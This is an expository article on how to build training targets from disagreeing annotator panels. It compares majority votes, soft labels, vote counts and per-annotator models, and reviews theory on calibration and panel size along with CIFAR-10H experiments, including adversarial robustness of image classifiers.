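# Majority votes, soft labels and full verdict distributions as training targets when experts disagree

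## Three ways to turn a split panel into a training target

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that people have labelled, such as photographs with the name of the object in them, comments with a verdict on whether they offend, or scans with a diagnosis. Where the labels matter, dataset builders usually ask a panel of several people to label each example, and the panel often disagrees. Training needs a definite target for every example, so someone has to decide how to turn a split panel's verdicts into one. That choice affects how often the model is right and how confident it is when it is wrong.

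For decades the common practice was to settle disagreements before training, by vote or by discussion, and to discard the individual verdicts. Dawid and Skene gave this practice a statistical form in 1979 by treating the true answer as hidden and each verdict as a noisy reading of it. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, survey methods that keep the votes and train on them. Their examples include a 2008 proposal by Sheng and colleagues to repeat an example once for each label it received, and 2019 experiments in which Peterson and colleagues trained image classifiers on vote shares. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement in which several answers are plausible, as opposed to slips of attention, and asked dataset builders to publish every annotator's label, if only for part of the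 data. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, review more than 120 works on language and find a gradual move from predicting the consensus to predicting individual annotators and then groups, though there are still few models of the full distribution.

### One photograph, five doctors

Suppose five eye doctors look at the same retinal photograph and each say whether the patient needs a referral. Adler, Baros and Chen say yes, while Dahl and Eze say no. With the answers in the order (yes, no), the majority label is (1, 0). A unanimous yes would give the same label, so no later step can recover the disagreement. The soft label is (0.6, 0.4), which preserves the split but not the size of the panel, since sixty doctors against forty would give the same two numbers. The verdict distribution is the full record of three yes votes and two no votes, including which doctor cast each one.

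A classifier computes a raw score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities q = (q₁, q₂) that add up to one. (The conversion, called softmax, exponentiates each score and divides by the total.) Training compares q with the target t through the cross-entropy loss

L(t, q) = −Σₖ tₖ log qₖ

with natural logarithms, and then shifts the scores slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction is the opposite of the gradient, and for softmax and cross-entropy together the gradient is simply q − t, the prediction minus the target.

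| Target | Loss on the photograph | Gradient in the scores | Prediction with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label (1, 0) | −log q₁ | q − (1, 0) | yes, with probability tending to 1 |
| Soft label (0.6, 0.4) | −0.6 log q₁ − 0.4 log q₂ | q − (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Vote counts (3, 2) | −3 log q₁ − 2 log q₂ | 5 × [q − (0.6, 0.4)] | (0.6, 0.4) |

If a model currently gives yes a probability of 0.8, the gradient against the majority label is (−0.2, 0.2), so the next step raises the score for yes. But the gradient against the soft label is (0.2, −0.2), so the next step lowers that score. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) derive both gradients in *Same Target, Different Basins*. They also show that drawing one vote at random for each pass through the data has the same expected loss as using the soft label.

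An identity used in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) shows why the soft label pulls the model to 0.6 and no further: cross-entropy between the vote shares p and the model's prediction q equals H(p) + KL(p‖q). The first term is the entropy of the votes, which measures how divided the panel is and doesn't depend on the model. The second, the KL divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q = p. On the 3–2 photograph, the loss therefore can't fall below 0.673, and a model that answers yes with probability 0.99 has a loss of 1.848. Against the majority label, the same prediction has a loss of 0.010, and raising the probability to 0.999 would reduce the loss to a tenth of that.

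Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, extend the argument to temperature scaling, a common way to correct an overconfident model after training by dividing all its scores by a single number. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that majority labels make this number too small, so the corrected model is still overconfident on split cases.

The "probability tending to 1" in the table applies only to a case that the model can treat on its own. More often, a model cannot tell similar cases apart and has to give them all the same prediction. Majority labels then exaggerate the pool's leaning, and larger panels exaggerate it more. Suppose each doctor in a large pool has a 0.6 probability of saying yes to photographs of a certain look. Panels of five drawn from that pool would return a yes majority on about 68% of such photographs, so a model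 trained on majority labels would predict yes with a probability near 0.68. With panels of 51, it would predict yes with a probability near 0.93.

### Two votes of three, 200 of 300

If the votes on a case are independent draws, each with probability qₖ of being answer k, the vote counts follow a multinomial distribution (binomial when there are two answers). The negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant, −Σₖ Yₖ log qₖ, where Yₖ is the number of votes for answer k. This is the soft-label loss multiplied by the number of voters N, so the best prediction for the case stays the same, but the penalty for missing it grows with N.

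Two yes votes out of three and 200 out of 300 both give a soft label of 0.667. If the model predicts 0.8, the soft-label loss gives both cases a gradient of 0.133 on the yes logit. The count likelihood multiplies that gradient by the number of votes, giving 0.4 for the small panel and 40 for the large one. The large panel gets more weight because it is stronger evidence of the true share of yes votes. Its result is about 24 million times as likely if that share is two thirds as it is if opinion is evenly divided, compared with only 1.2 times for the small panel.

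A milder way to account for panel size is to smooth the share. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels for TikTok, scores its classifiers against (k + 1)/(N + 2), where k is the number of positive votes among N annotators. This is the average of all possible shares, weighted by how well each fits the votes, assuming every share was equally plausible beforehand. Two positive votes out of three give 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and 200 out of 300 give 0.666 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The two soft labels now differ slightly, but the target still omits the much larger difference in certainty unless N is stored with it.

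Some soft labels are not vote shares. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes dividing the vote counts by N, but also a version that applies softmax to the raw counts. With softmax, the majority verdict gets 0.73 when the vote is three to two or two to one, and a value that a computer can't distinguish from 1 when the vote is 200 to 100. This label depends on the margin in votes, so on a large panel it amounts to a majority label.

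The count likelihood gives more weight to cases with more votes. This is justified if the votes are independent and the model can fit every case, but neither condition can be safely assumed. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) compared the three targets on 32,000 personal anecdotes from Reddit, with 625,000 verdicts by forum members on who was in the wrong. Some anecdotes had thousands more votes than others. The researchers trained the same language model, RoBERTa, on each target. Its cross-entropy against the vote shares was 1.043 with majority labels, 1.027 with soft labels and 1.045 with counts (lower is better). They suspect that the uneven weights explain why counts did worse than soft labels. On a companion dataset with exactly five training votes per case, where the count loss is five times the soft-label loss, both targets scored 0.570.

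*Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (2021) discounts large panels in a principled way. It starts from binomial votes, then lets the vote share vary from case to case around the model's prediction, which gives the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution. A parameter α₀ sets how much the share varies, and as α₀ grows, the distribution approaches the plain multinomial. With α₀ = 9, three votes give the model about as much information as 2.5 independent ones, and 300 votes about as much as 9.7. Because votes on the same case resemble each other, those after the first few dozen add little information about similar cases.

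Lourie and colleagues use the same distribution to resolve an ambiguity in softmax outputs. An output of 0.5 can mean that the panel will split evenly, or that it will be unanimous but the model cannot predict which way. A Dirichlet-multinomial output layer produces two positive numbers instead of two probabilities. The pair (50, 50) represents a panel that is almost surely divided, and (0.1, 0.1) represents one that is almost surely unanimous. On the anecdotes, this layer matched soft labels in cross-entropy, at 1.027, so providing the additional information did not worsen that measure.

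### Keeping the names

Counts still omit who voted. The direct way to use the names is to give the model a separate output for each expert. Xu and Jurgens describe the general form: a shared network turns the case into an internal representation, and on top of it each expert j has a small output layer that predicts that expert's verdict. The loss is

Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(yᵢⱼ, qⱼ(xᵢ))

where yᵢⱼ is expert j's verdict on case i, ℓ is ordinary cross-entropy, and j runs only over the experts who judged that case, so nobody has to label everything. For the photograph above, the outputs for Adler, Baros and Chen have the target (1, 0) and those for Dahl and Eze the target (0, 1). If all five outputs fit perfectly, their average is 0.6, the soft label again.

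The gain comes from the other cases, such as when Dahl declines to refer most borderline patients. The network can learn this as Dahl's habit, and the averaging step can correct for it. Guan and colleagues built such a network for diabetic eye disease, and it learns how much weight to give each doctor. The design becomes awkward with thousands of crowd workers who each label a handful of items. For that situation, Xu and Jurgens point to models that represent each annotator by a short list of numbers instead of an output layer.

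Knowing which expert gave each verdict also makes it possible to estimate how reliable each expert is. The Dawid-Skene method estimates a table of error rates for each expert together with the hidden true answers. It gives every answer a probability, which can serve as a soft label. Unlike a vote share, this probability is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be true, assuming that there is a single true answer and that experts err independently given that answer.

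Even a complete record of votes may not show how confident each expert was. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) therefore collects probabilities from each annotator and averages them. If Adler, Baros and Chen each put the probability of referral at 0.6 while Dahl and Eze put it at 0.1, the average is 0.4, which leans against referral even though the panel voted 3–2 for it.

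### Labels from a discussion

All these targets rest on verdicts that the doctors reached separately, whereas adjudication has the doctors discuss their disagreements. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) list it with two simpler ways to settle a split, which are taking the majority of at least three graders and letting a senior colleague decide where two graders differ. In their study of diabetic eye disease, three retina specialists first graded every image alone. Each then reviewed all images with any disagreement, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until the three agreed on a grade. They also tightened the definitions during this process, because the official scale did not make clear, for example, whether an image with numerous haemorrhages was moderate or severe.

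The loss treats an adjudicated label like any other single answer, so the gradient is again the prediction minus a one and a zero, but discussion can change which class gets the one. If Dahl points out that the red dot that alarmed three colleagues is dust on the lens, a 3–2 vote for referral can become a unanimous decision against it. No arithmetic on the five original votes could have produced that label. However, the split is lost unless someone saves the first-round votes, and the panel discusses only the images on which somebody dissented, so a mistake that every specialist made goes unexamined.

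### Yardsticks

Accuracy is the share of cases on which the model's top answer matches the reference standard, so its meaning depends on where the reference comes from. If the reference is a panel's majority vote, accuracy measures agreement with the panel, and a model loses points when it is right and the majority is wrong. Measuring accuracy against the truth requires evidence from outside the vote, such as a later laboratory result. Expert labels do not automatically provide such evidence. Uma and colleagues discuss LabelMe, a set of photographs whose eight categories include "street", "inside city" and "tall building". The crowd's majority matched the expert label on 77% of images. Merging the overlapping categories into three broad ones raised the figure to 95%, so most of the apparent error came from the list of categories.

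Calibration concerns the model's stated confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of cases in bin m and N the number of all cases. If a model is 90% confident on a hundred cases and right on ninety of them, those cases add nothing to the error.

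ECE is calculated from accuracy and confidence, so it too depends on the reference. Suppose a test set contains only photographs with 3–2 votes, and a model always gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.6. Scored against the majority, the model is always right but only 60% confident, so its ECE is 0.4. Scored against one randomly chosen doctor from each panel, its expected accuracy is 60%, which matches its confidence. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) found the same effect in real data, using sentence pairs with a hundred votes each. An artificial model that output the exact vote shares had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority, worse than an ordinary language model's 0.14. They propose instead comparing, for each case, the model's probability for each answer with the probability that a person would choose it.

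That proposal defines calibration to the votes, meaning that when the model gives an answer 70% probability, about 70% of experts choose it. Calibration to the truth is a separate property, meaning that such answers are correct about 70% of the time. Some of the literature conflates the two. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) holds that a model with high confidence in one answer where annotators are evenly split is not calibrated "in any meaningful sense". That seems right for a question of taste, but not for a blurred photograph of a real cat, because a model that recognises the cat may have good reason to be confident even when annotators are split.

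Tao and colleagues' terms can cause the same confusion. Their "true label" is a random draw from the annotators' verdicts, so their "true-label" error measures calibration to the votes. One of their small experiments shows how much the choice of reference can matter. They generated artificial points in three clusters, with annotators split 70 to 30 on the middle one. Temperature scaling on majority labels cut the ECE against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the ECE against the votes from 6.26% to 9.64%.

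KL divergence, Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), measures directly how far the prediction q is from the vote shares p. For the 3–2 photograph, it is zero at a prediction of 0.6, 0.31 at 0.9 and 1.18 at 0.99. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. The reversed divergence, with p and q exchanged, is also zero only when q = p, though Singh and colleagues mistakenly say it would be smallest for a model that puts all its probability on a single answer. The two divergences favor different predictions only when the model is unable to match the votes.

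Entropy correlation measures whether the model is unsure on the same cases that divide the panel. It takes the entropy −Σₖ rₖ log rₖ of the votes and of the prediction on each case, then correlates the two series over the test set. Entropy is zero for a unanimous vote and 0.693 for an even split between two answers. This measure should not be used alone. Uma and colleagues give the example of a panel with shares (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and a model that predicts (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2). The entropies are equal, but the model gives no probability to either answer the panel chose.

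### A panel with a known truth

The correct answers are seldom known for cases judged by real panels, so an artificial panel is useful for working out how vote shares relate to the chance of being right, and when a model can become more accurate than the panel whose verdicts it was trained on. In this example, five experts judge cases with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Nine cases in ten are ordinary, and each expert is right on these with probability 0.7. The tenth is misleading because some feature, such as a speck on the lens that resembles a haemorrhage, draws most people to the wrong answer, and each expert is right with probability 0.2.

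The five experts do not confer, and they cannot tell whether a case is ordinary or misleading. Given the type of case, their verdicts are independent. They are equally skilled, so only the number of votes for each verdict matters, not who cast them. Mistakes on ordinary cases are independent, and more votes from the same pool would tend to outweigh them. On a misleading case, the experts share an error that additional experts would most likely repeat.

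## What theory predicts when many labelers share one rule

This section sets aside the misleading cases and assumes that all the experts apply the same rule and make independent mistakes, mostly on borderline cases. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026; first version 2022) analyzes what a model learns from such a panel as the panel grows.

In their setting each case is a list of d numerical features x, and the shared rule is a list of weights θ*, one for each feature. The weighted sum s = θ*·x is the case's score. The correct answer is yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative. Each of the m labelers independently says yes with probability

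σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

so a score of 0.85 draws a yes from 70% of labelers and a score of 3 from 95%. Statisticians call a curve of this kind, which turns scores into probabilities, a link function. Logistic regression assumes exactly this link, and the question is whether to fit it to all the labels or only to the majority label of each case. Since every case has the same number of votes, fitting all the labels amounts to fitting the soft labels.

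### Direction and scale

Cheng and colleagues assess the direction u* and the length t* of the weights θ* separately. The direction determines which side of the boundary a case falls on, and so which answer the model gives. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the share of cases on which the fitted rule and the true rule disagree is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. A model whose direction is off by nine degrees therefore gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases. The length, or scale, determines how quickly confidence rises with distance from the boundary. A model with the right direction and twice the right scale gives all the right answers, but where 70% of labelers say yes, it gives yes a probability of 84%.

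Their "classification error" is the distance between the fitted and true directions, and their "calibration error" is the distance between the full weight vectors. The second measures calibration to the votes, not to the truth. The correct answer here is always the one each labeler is most likely to give, so a model with the right direction is right every time, even on cases with a score of 0.85, where a single labeler is right only 70% of the time. A confidence of 70% on those cases matches the votes but understates the model's chance of being correct.

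### Why majorities inflate the scale

Let ρₘ(s) be the chance that a majority of m labelers is right on a case whose score has size s. With p = σ(s) and m odd, this is a binomial sum:

ρₘ(s) = Σᵢ C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(m−i), over all i greater than m/2

If each labeler is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 83.7% of the time and a majority of eleven 92.2%. Majority labels alone give a model no information to distinguish the panel of five from one labeler who is right 83.7% of the time.

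To find the weights that such a model ends up with, suppose that the features follow a standard normal distribution and that there are very many cases. Write z = u*·x for a case's position relative to the boundary, so that its score is t*z. The parts of x at right angles to u* have no bearing on the labels and average out to zero, so majority labels leave the direction unchanged. What remains is to find the scale t at which the gradient of the loss vanishes. Cheng and colleagues reduce this to one equation:

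E[ |z| · (1 − ρₘ(t*|z|)) ] = E[ |z| · 1/(1 + e^(t|z|)) ]

The left side is the majority's actual error rate, averaged over cases with more weight on those far from the boundary. The right side is the error rate implied by the model's stated confidence, averaged the same way. Training stops when the two are equal, so the model is then calibrated to the chance that a majority of m is right.

The square root comes from how votes behave near the boundary. There each labeler is right with probability p of about 1/2 + s/4, so the expected number of correct votes exceeds half the panel by about ms/4, with a standard deviation of about √m/2. Dividing the first by the second gives √m·s/2, so the majority is right with probability of about Φ(√m·s/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability depends on panel size only through √m·s, so a larger panel compresses the curve towards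 the boundary by a factor of √m, and the fitted scale grows in proportion. For normally distributed features the constant is π/√12, so the scale approaches 0.91·√m·t*.

For the 70% labeler, the log-odds, which is the scale of s, is 0.85 for a single vote, 1.64 for a majority of five (83.7%) and 2.47 for a majority of eleven (92.2%). The majority of five therefore multiplies the score by 1.93 and the majority of eleven by 2.91, compared with 2.03 and 3.01 from the formula.

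Dividing the inflation out afterwards requires outside knowledge. Cheng and colleagues prove that for any panel size m and any scale, some link function produces the same majority labels, so one cannot tell from the labels alone how often the individual labelers agreed. Even when both m and the link are known, the variance of the best possible estimate of the scale grows as √m, so larger panels make it harder to infer from majority labels how divided the labelers were.

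### Only near-ties inform

The model also learns the direction more slowly from majority labels. With n cases and m labelers per case, the variance of the fitted direction is proportional to 1/(nm) when the model trains on all the labels and to 1/(n√m) when it trains on majorities. Halving the typical angle between the fitted and the true rule therefore takes four times as many labelers with all the labels, but sixteen times as many with majorities. Cheng and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the 1/√m rate using only majority labels.

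A label carries information about the boundary only if its value was uncertain. Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution. On 97% of cases, a single labeler has less than a 90% chance of being right. That share falls to 74% for a majority of five and 20% for a majority of 101. On the remaining cases, the majority's answer is nearly certain and would be the same if the boundary moved a little. With m labelers per case, the band of informative cases narrows as 1/√m, so majority votes on n cases retain about as much information as n√m of the nm individual labels.

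The size of this loss depends on how noisy the problem is. Cheng and colleagues describe the noise with an exponent β, where the share of cases on which the labelers' probability of a yes lies within ε of one half shrinks as ε^β. A small β means that near-ties are common. The variance with majority labels is then proportional to m^(−(2−β)/2). Normally distributed features have β = 1, which gives the 1/√m above. As β approaches 0 and almost every case becomes a near-tie, majority labels do nearly as well as the full set of labels. With majority labels, a larger panel no longer helps at β = 2 and does harm beyond that, because the labels become so clean that many different boundaries fit them and the fitted one becomes unstable. In this model, keeping individual votes has the largest advantage when the problem is easy, contrary to the intuition that they matter most on hard problems.

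### A wrong noise model

All of this assumes that the labelers follow the logistic curve, but they may not. Someone who presses the wrong button on one case in twenty is never more than 95% likely to give the right label, however clear the case. Even if each labeler follows a logistic curve, a panel that mixes careful and careless ones does not, because an average of logistic curves with different slopes is not logistic.

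With a wrong curve, the variance of the direction learned from all the labels has two parts:

variance ∝ (1/n) · ( E[gap²] + E[vote noise]/m )

The gap on a given case is the difference between the model's probability and the labelers' real one. Each gap shifts the weights slightly in one direction. These shifts cancel over all possible cases but not exactly over the n cases in the training set, and more votes on the same cases only repeat the same shifts. So as the panel grows, the second term disappears but the first does not change.

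Majority labels avoid this problem. Far from the boundary, the majority is nearly always right and the model is nearly certain, so the gap between them is small whatever the shape of the labelers' curve. Close to the boundary, any smooth curve is nearly a straight line. The variance keeps falling as 1/√m, and for large panels the ranking of the two targets reverses.

| | All labels | Majority labels |
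|---|---|---|
| Variance of the direction, right noise model | falls as 1/m | falls as 1/√m |
| Variance of the direction, wrong noise model | levels off | falls as 1/√m |
| Scale, right noise model | correct | too large by about √m |
| Scale, wrong noise model | off by a fixed factor | too large by about √m |

These are orders of growth, so they do not determine how many labelers it takes for the majority to overtake. The reversal also applies only to the answers, and the majority-trained model remains overconfident about the votes either way.

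A third option is to learn the noise along with the rule. Cheng and colleagues show that if labeler j follows σ(αⱼs), where αⱼ is the labeler's skill, and some method estimates every αⱼ consistently, then refitting on all the labels with these estimates restores the 1/m rate. This is a theoretical reason to record which labeler cast each vote.

The results so far assumed a symmetry in the features that kept the learned direction right on average, so a wrong model only slowed learning. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2025) proves that without this symmetry, training a wrong model on individual labels can produce a rule almost at right angles to the best one, even though the best rule is linear and within the model's reach. Training on majority labels leads to the best rule as m grows.

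A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model sees a single measurement, which is equally often −1, 1 or 20, and 30%, 60% and 70% of labelers say yes at those values. A threshold at zero gives the majority answer in all three cases. But a logistic curve steep enough to separate −1 from 1 would give a probability close to 1 at 20, where 30% of labelers say no. The best logistic fit to the soft labels gives probabilities of 0.43, 0.46 and 0.71, so the model answers no at 1, although 60% of labelers say yes. Training on majority votes of 51 labelers changes the three shares to roughly 0, 0.93 and 1, and the model's probability at 1 rises above 0.9. With majority votes of 11 labelers, it is only 0.44, so the model still answers no.

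The soft label is therefore the ideal target for each individual case, but a model that cannot match all the vote shares may get fewer answers right as it fits them more closely. Cheng and Duchi show that very little misfit is enough to cause this when there are three or more possible answers. Even with normally distributed features, a departure from the logistic curve on an arbitrarily small set of scores can tilt the rule learned from individual labels. They illustrate the remedy, training on majority votes, with simulated labelers whose scores shrink to a tenth beyond a certain distance from the centre. The majority-trained rule approached the right one as the panel grew from 1 to 1,024 labelers, even when the total was fixed at 640,000 labels, so that larger panels labeled fewer cases.

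Most of these guarantees are for panels of unlimited size, and the general bounds for finite panels are very loose. One bound, which makes no assumption about the noise, places no limit on an excess error of ten percentage points until there are about 11,800 labelers per case. Aggregation can also mean using the share of labelers who gave each answer instead of a majority vote. For ranking k items from pairwise comparisons, Cheng and Duchi show that regression on these frequencies reliably leads to the right order, given at least k comparisons per case, while no convex loss on single comparisons does.

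### Birds, photographs and simulated labelers

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on two real datasets and one partly artificial one. One of these, BlueBirds, has 108 photographs of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, with 39 labels each from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They took features from a pretrained image network, reduced them from 2,048 to 25 and fitted logistic regression for every panel size from 1 to 35, repeating this 100 times. Classification improved with panel size whether they trained on majority labels or on all the labels, but using all the labels gave clearly lower classification and calibration errors.

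The second dataset was CIFAR-10H, a set of everyday photographs with about fifty votes each, recast as yes-or-no questions such as "is this a cat?". On all 10,000 images the results for the two targets hardly differed, which is unsurprising because more than 80% of the images have a unanimous vote. On only the 441 images where at most 90% of the annotators agreed, majority votes again brought less improvement than the full set of votes.

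Both tests count a prediction as wrong whenever it differs from an annotator's vote, so they measure agreement with the crowd, not whether the bird was a bunting. In the third experiment, the correct answers are known. It uses the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 and simulated labelers that draw their answers from a neural network's output probabilities, which the researchers could make sharper to imitate experts or flatter to imitate a careless crowd. Training on all the labels gave the lowest error, and training on majority labels gave the highest. Labels from the Dawid-Skene method and from GLAD, a related method that also estimates how ambiguous each case is, fell in between. Both methods did better when they supplied probabilities than when they supplied single answers.

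The noise model in that experiment was correct by construction, and the full votes also did better than majority labels in the other two. The experiments therefore support the first half of the theory, but none shows majority labels doing better because the noise model is wrong. The evidence for that second half is the proofs and Cheng and Duchi's simulation.

In practice, one kind of error can fall while the other stays the same. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on POPQUORN, a politeness dataset of 3,700 texts with five possible ratings and about seven raters per text. Accuracy was 52.0% with either target, but soft labels lowered the KL divergence from the raters' votes from 0.430 to 0.361.

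### Exact probabilities and single draws

*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two extremes, training on the exact probability of each answer and training on one answer drawn from those probabilities. It uses the same logistic model, with a rule that depends on only s of the d features. Ordinary training recovers the rule perfectly from exact probabilities when there are more cases than features, but with one sampled label per case it keeps an excess loss of at least order (d − 1)/n.

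This lower bound applies to every method that works equally well when the feature space is rotated, including gradient descent on a standard network with a fully connected first layer. Such methods cannot favour rules that use few features, so they need data to rule out the irrelevant ones. Writing each weight as a product of two numbers and training both removes this rotational symmetry and reduces the excess loss to order s·log(d)/n. In a simulation with 50 features, five of them relevant, and 1,000 cases, the modified method had lower validation error than the unmodified one. Part of the harm from hard labels therefore depends on the training method.

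Ghosh and colleagues draw each label once and keep it, so their result does not conflict with the equivalence that Gheibi and Ghazizadeh showed for labels redrawn on every pass through the data.

Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, calculate how many neurons are enough for a network with one hidden layer to reach a training error below ε. With soft labels, the number is of order 1/(γ²ε), where γ measures how well separated the two classes are. With hard labels, their bound is of order 1/γ⁴, which is larger when the classes are hard to separate. Both bounds give sufficient sizes, so the comparison does not prove that hard labels need a larger network.

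Their experiment supports the same conclusion, though. Networks were trained to tell whether a handwritten digit is greater than four. A network with four hidden neurons reached 88.8% accuracy with hard labels and 95.6% with soft ones, and with eight neurons the gap shrank to 95.8% against 96.6%. The soft labels came from a larger network that was 98.3% accurate. The theorem also assumes that every soft label leans towards the correct class by some margin, which a human panel does not guarantee.

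### Where real panels depart from the model

Cheng and colleagues' model allows some labelers to be noisier than others but assumes they all share one boundary, where each is equally likely to say yes or no. A doctor who declines to refer most borderline patients breaks this assumption, because that doctor is undecided at a different point. If one doctor goes mainly by haemorrhages and another by swelling, there may be no single linear rule behind the votes to recover, and the majority's own boundary may be curved.

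Independence is an equally strong assumption. Colleagues who trained together tend to hesitate over the same images for reasons that the recorded features do not capture, so their m votes carry less information than m independent votes. A shared error does more damage because it can become part of θ*. If every labeler mistakes specks on the lens for haemorrhages, then θ*, the rule assumed to be true, includes that error, and a model that recovers θ* perfectly will repeat it.

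The rates apply to a linear model with a fixed number of features as the number of cases grows. The experiments stay close to this setting by fitting linear models to features from pretrained networks. A large network trained from scratch can usually fit every majority label in its training set. When labels are perfectly separable, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimize it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their asymptotic results do not apply in that case.

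## Everyday photographs with fifty votes each

Researchers have also used CIFAR-10H, one of the photograph sets on which Cheng and colleagues fitted their linear models, in a series of experiments with large networks. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built it by collecting 511,400 judgments on 10,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image belongs to one of ten categories, such as frog, ship or truck. The judges were 2,571 online workers, not experts, who each sorted 200 images in about fifteen minutes for $1.50. The researchers excluded 14 of them for getting too many obvious images wrong, and the rest supplied 47 to 63 votes per image, with an average of 51.

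Telling a frog from a ship takes no training, and Peterson and colleagues chose such small images partly because people hardly ever disagree about sharp ones. Even so, the average worker agreed with the dataset's original label 95% of the time, according to *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) notes that the collection procedure was meant to keep errors low, with no time limit, a fixed workload and checks on attention. CIFAR-10H is therefore a mild case of disagreement. Unlike most expert panels, it has the advantage of original labels that exist independently of the votes, so accuracy measures more than agreement with the crowd, although those labels contain some mistakes.

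### Photographs unlike the training set

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image network on 9,000 of the photographs at a time, once with the vote shares as soft labels and once with the dataset's original single labels. They did not compare soft labels with the crowd's majority vote. They tested the networks on sets of photographs that were increasingly different from the training set. Every network did better with soft labels on every test set. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on 50,000 images from the same source, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the most distant set, where a zebra counted as a horse and a gazelle as a deer.

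Cross-entropy against the original labels fell by much more, from 0.7 to 0.5 on the similar images (29%) and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the distant ones (38%). It fell because the networks trained on votes were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

Any method that makes a network less confident can reduce the loss on its mistakes, so these figures alone don't prove that the votes mattered. In a second experiment, the researchers first trained the networks on 50,000 ordinarily labeled images, then trained them further on the 9,000 with various targets. One target was a class-level soft label, which gives every image of a cat, for example, the average of the votes on all cat images. For the VGG network, the cross-entropy against the votes on held-out images was 0.54 with single labels, 0.42 with class-level labels and 0.34 with each image's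 own votes. So 60% of the improvement required only general knowledge of which classes people confuse. For another network, Wide ResNet, that share was 40%.

The evidence for image-level votes was weaker on 2,000 newly collected photographs, scored against single labels. VGG's loss was 0.49 with each image's own votes and 0.51 with class-level labels. For a third network, PyramidNet, class-level labels gave the lower loss, 0.32 against 0.35. On held-out images, soft labels slightly raised the loss against the original labels, from 0.20 to 0.21 for VGG and from 0.14 to 0.17 for DenseNet. Peterson and colleagues report that accuracy did not fall in this experiment, but not that it rose. The 2019 accuracy gains came from networks trained on only 9,000 images.

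### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial attack changes the pixels of an image by amounts too small to matter to a person, chosen so that the network gives a wrong answer. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and ε is the largest change allowed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within the same limit.

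When each pixel could change by at most 4 levels out of 256, the FGSM attack reduced the average accuracy of Peterson and colleagues' eight networks to 21% after training on single labels and to 24.5% after training on votes. The votes helped five networks, harmed two and made no difference to one. The largest gains were for a variant of ResNet, from 17% to 29%, and for Wide ResNet, from 24% to 35%. Training on votes also lowered average cross-entropy after the attack from 5.7 to 2.8. The PGD attack reduced accuracy to 0% with single labels and 1% with votes, although the loss rose more slowly in the networks trained on votes, so an attacker had to do more work.

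Later work gives further reason to doubt the FGSM result. An attack that follows the gradient can fail because the gradient is uninformative, even when small changes to the image would still fool the network. The best evidence concerns label smoothing, which softens labels without any votes. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, found that it generally improved resistance to four kinds of attack, including FGSM. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, then tested it against stronger attacks. With a limit of 8, their smoothed network kept about 75% accuracy under PGD, while a network trained on ordinary labels kept none. An attack with better-chosen starting points reduced the 75% to 0.15%, and one that adapts its step size reduced it to 6.86%.

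Fu and colleagues also used PGD to alter images until an ordinary network misclassified them, then tested the smoothed network on the same images. It was 8% accurate. The smoothed network was still vulnerable to these changes, and smoothing had only made them harder to find by following that network's own gradient. For comparison, they tested a network that had undergone adversarial training, or training on attacked images. Its accuracy was about 49% under both of the stronger attacks and 85% on the images altered to fool the ordinary network.

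These tests did not use human votes, and the smoothing was extreme, with a target probability of only 0.19 for the correct answer and 0.09 for every other answer, whereas the crowd usually comes close to agreement. The comparison is indirect, but it fits the 1% accuracy that Peterson and colleagues measured under PGD. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, note that most proposed defenses have failed against stronger attacks adapted to them, and that adversarial training is among the few exceptions. Softer labels may still usefully supplement it. *Soften to Defend* (2024) reports gains from labels that the network itself refines during adversarial training, and tests them with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

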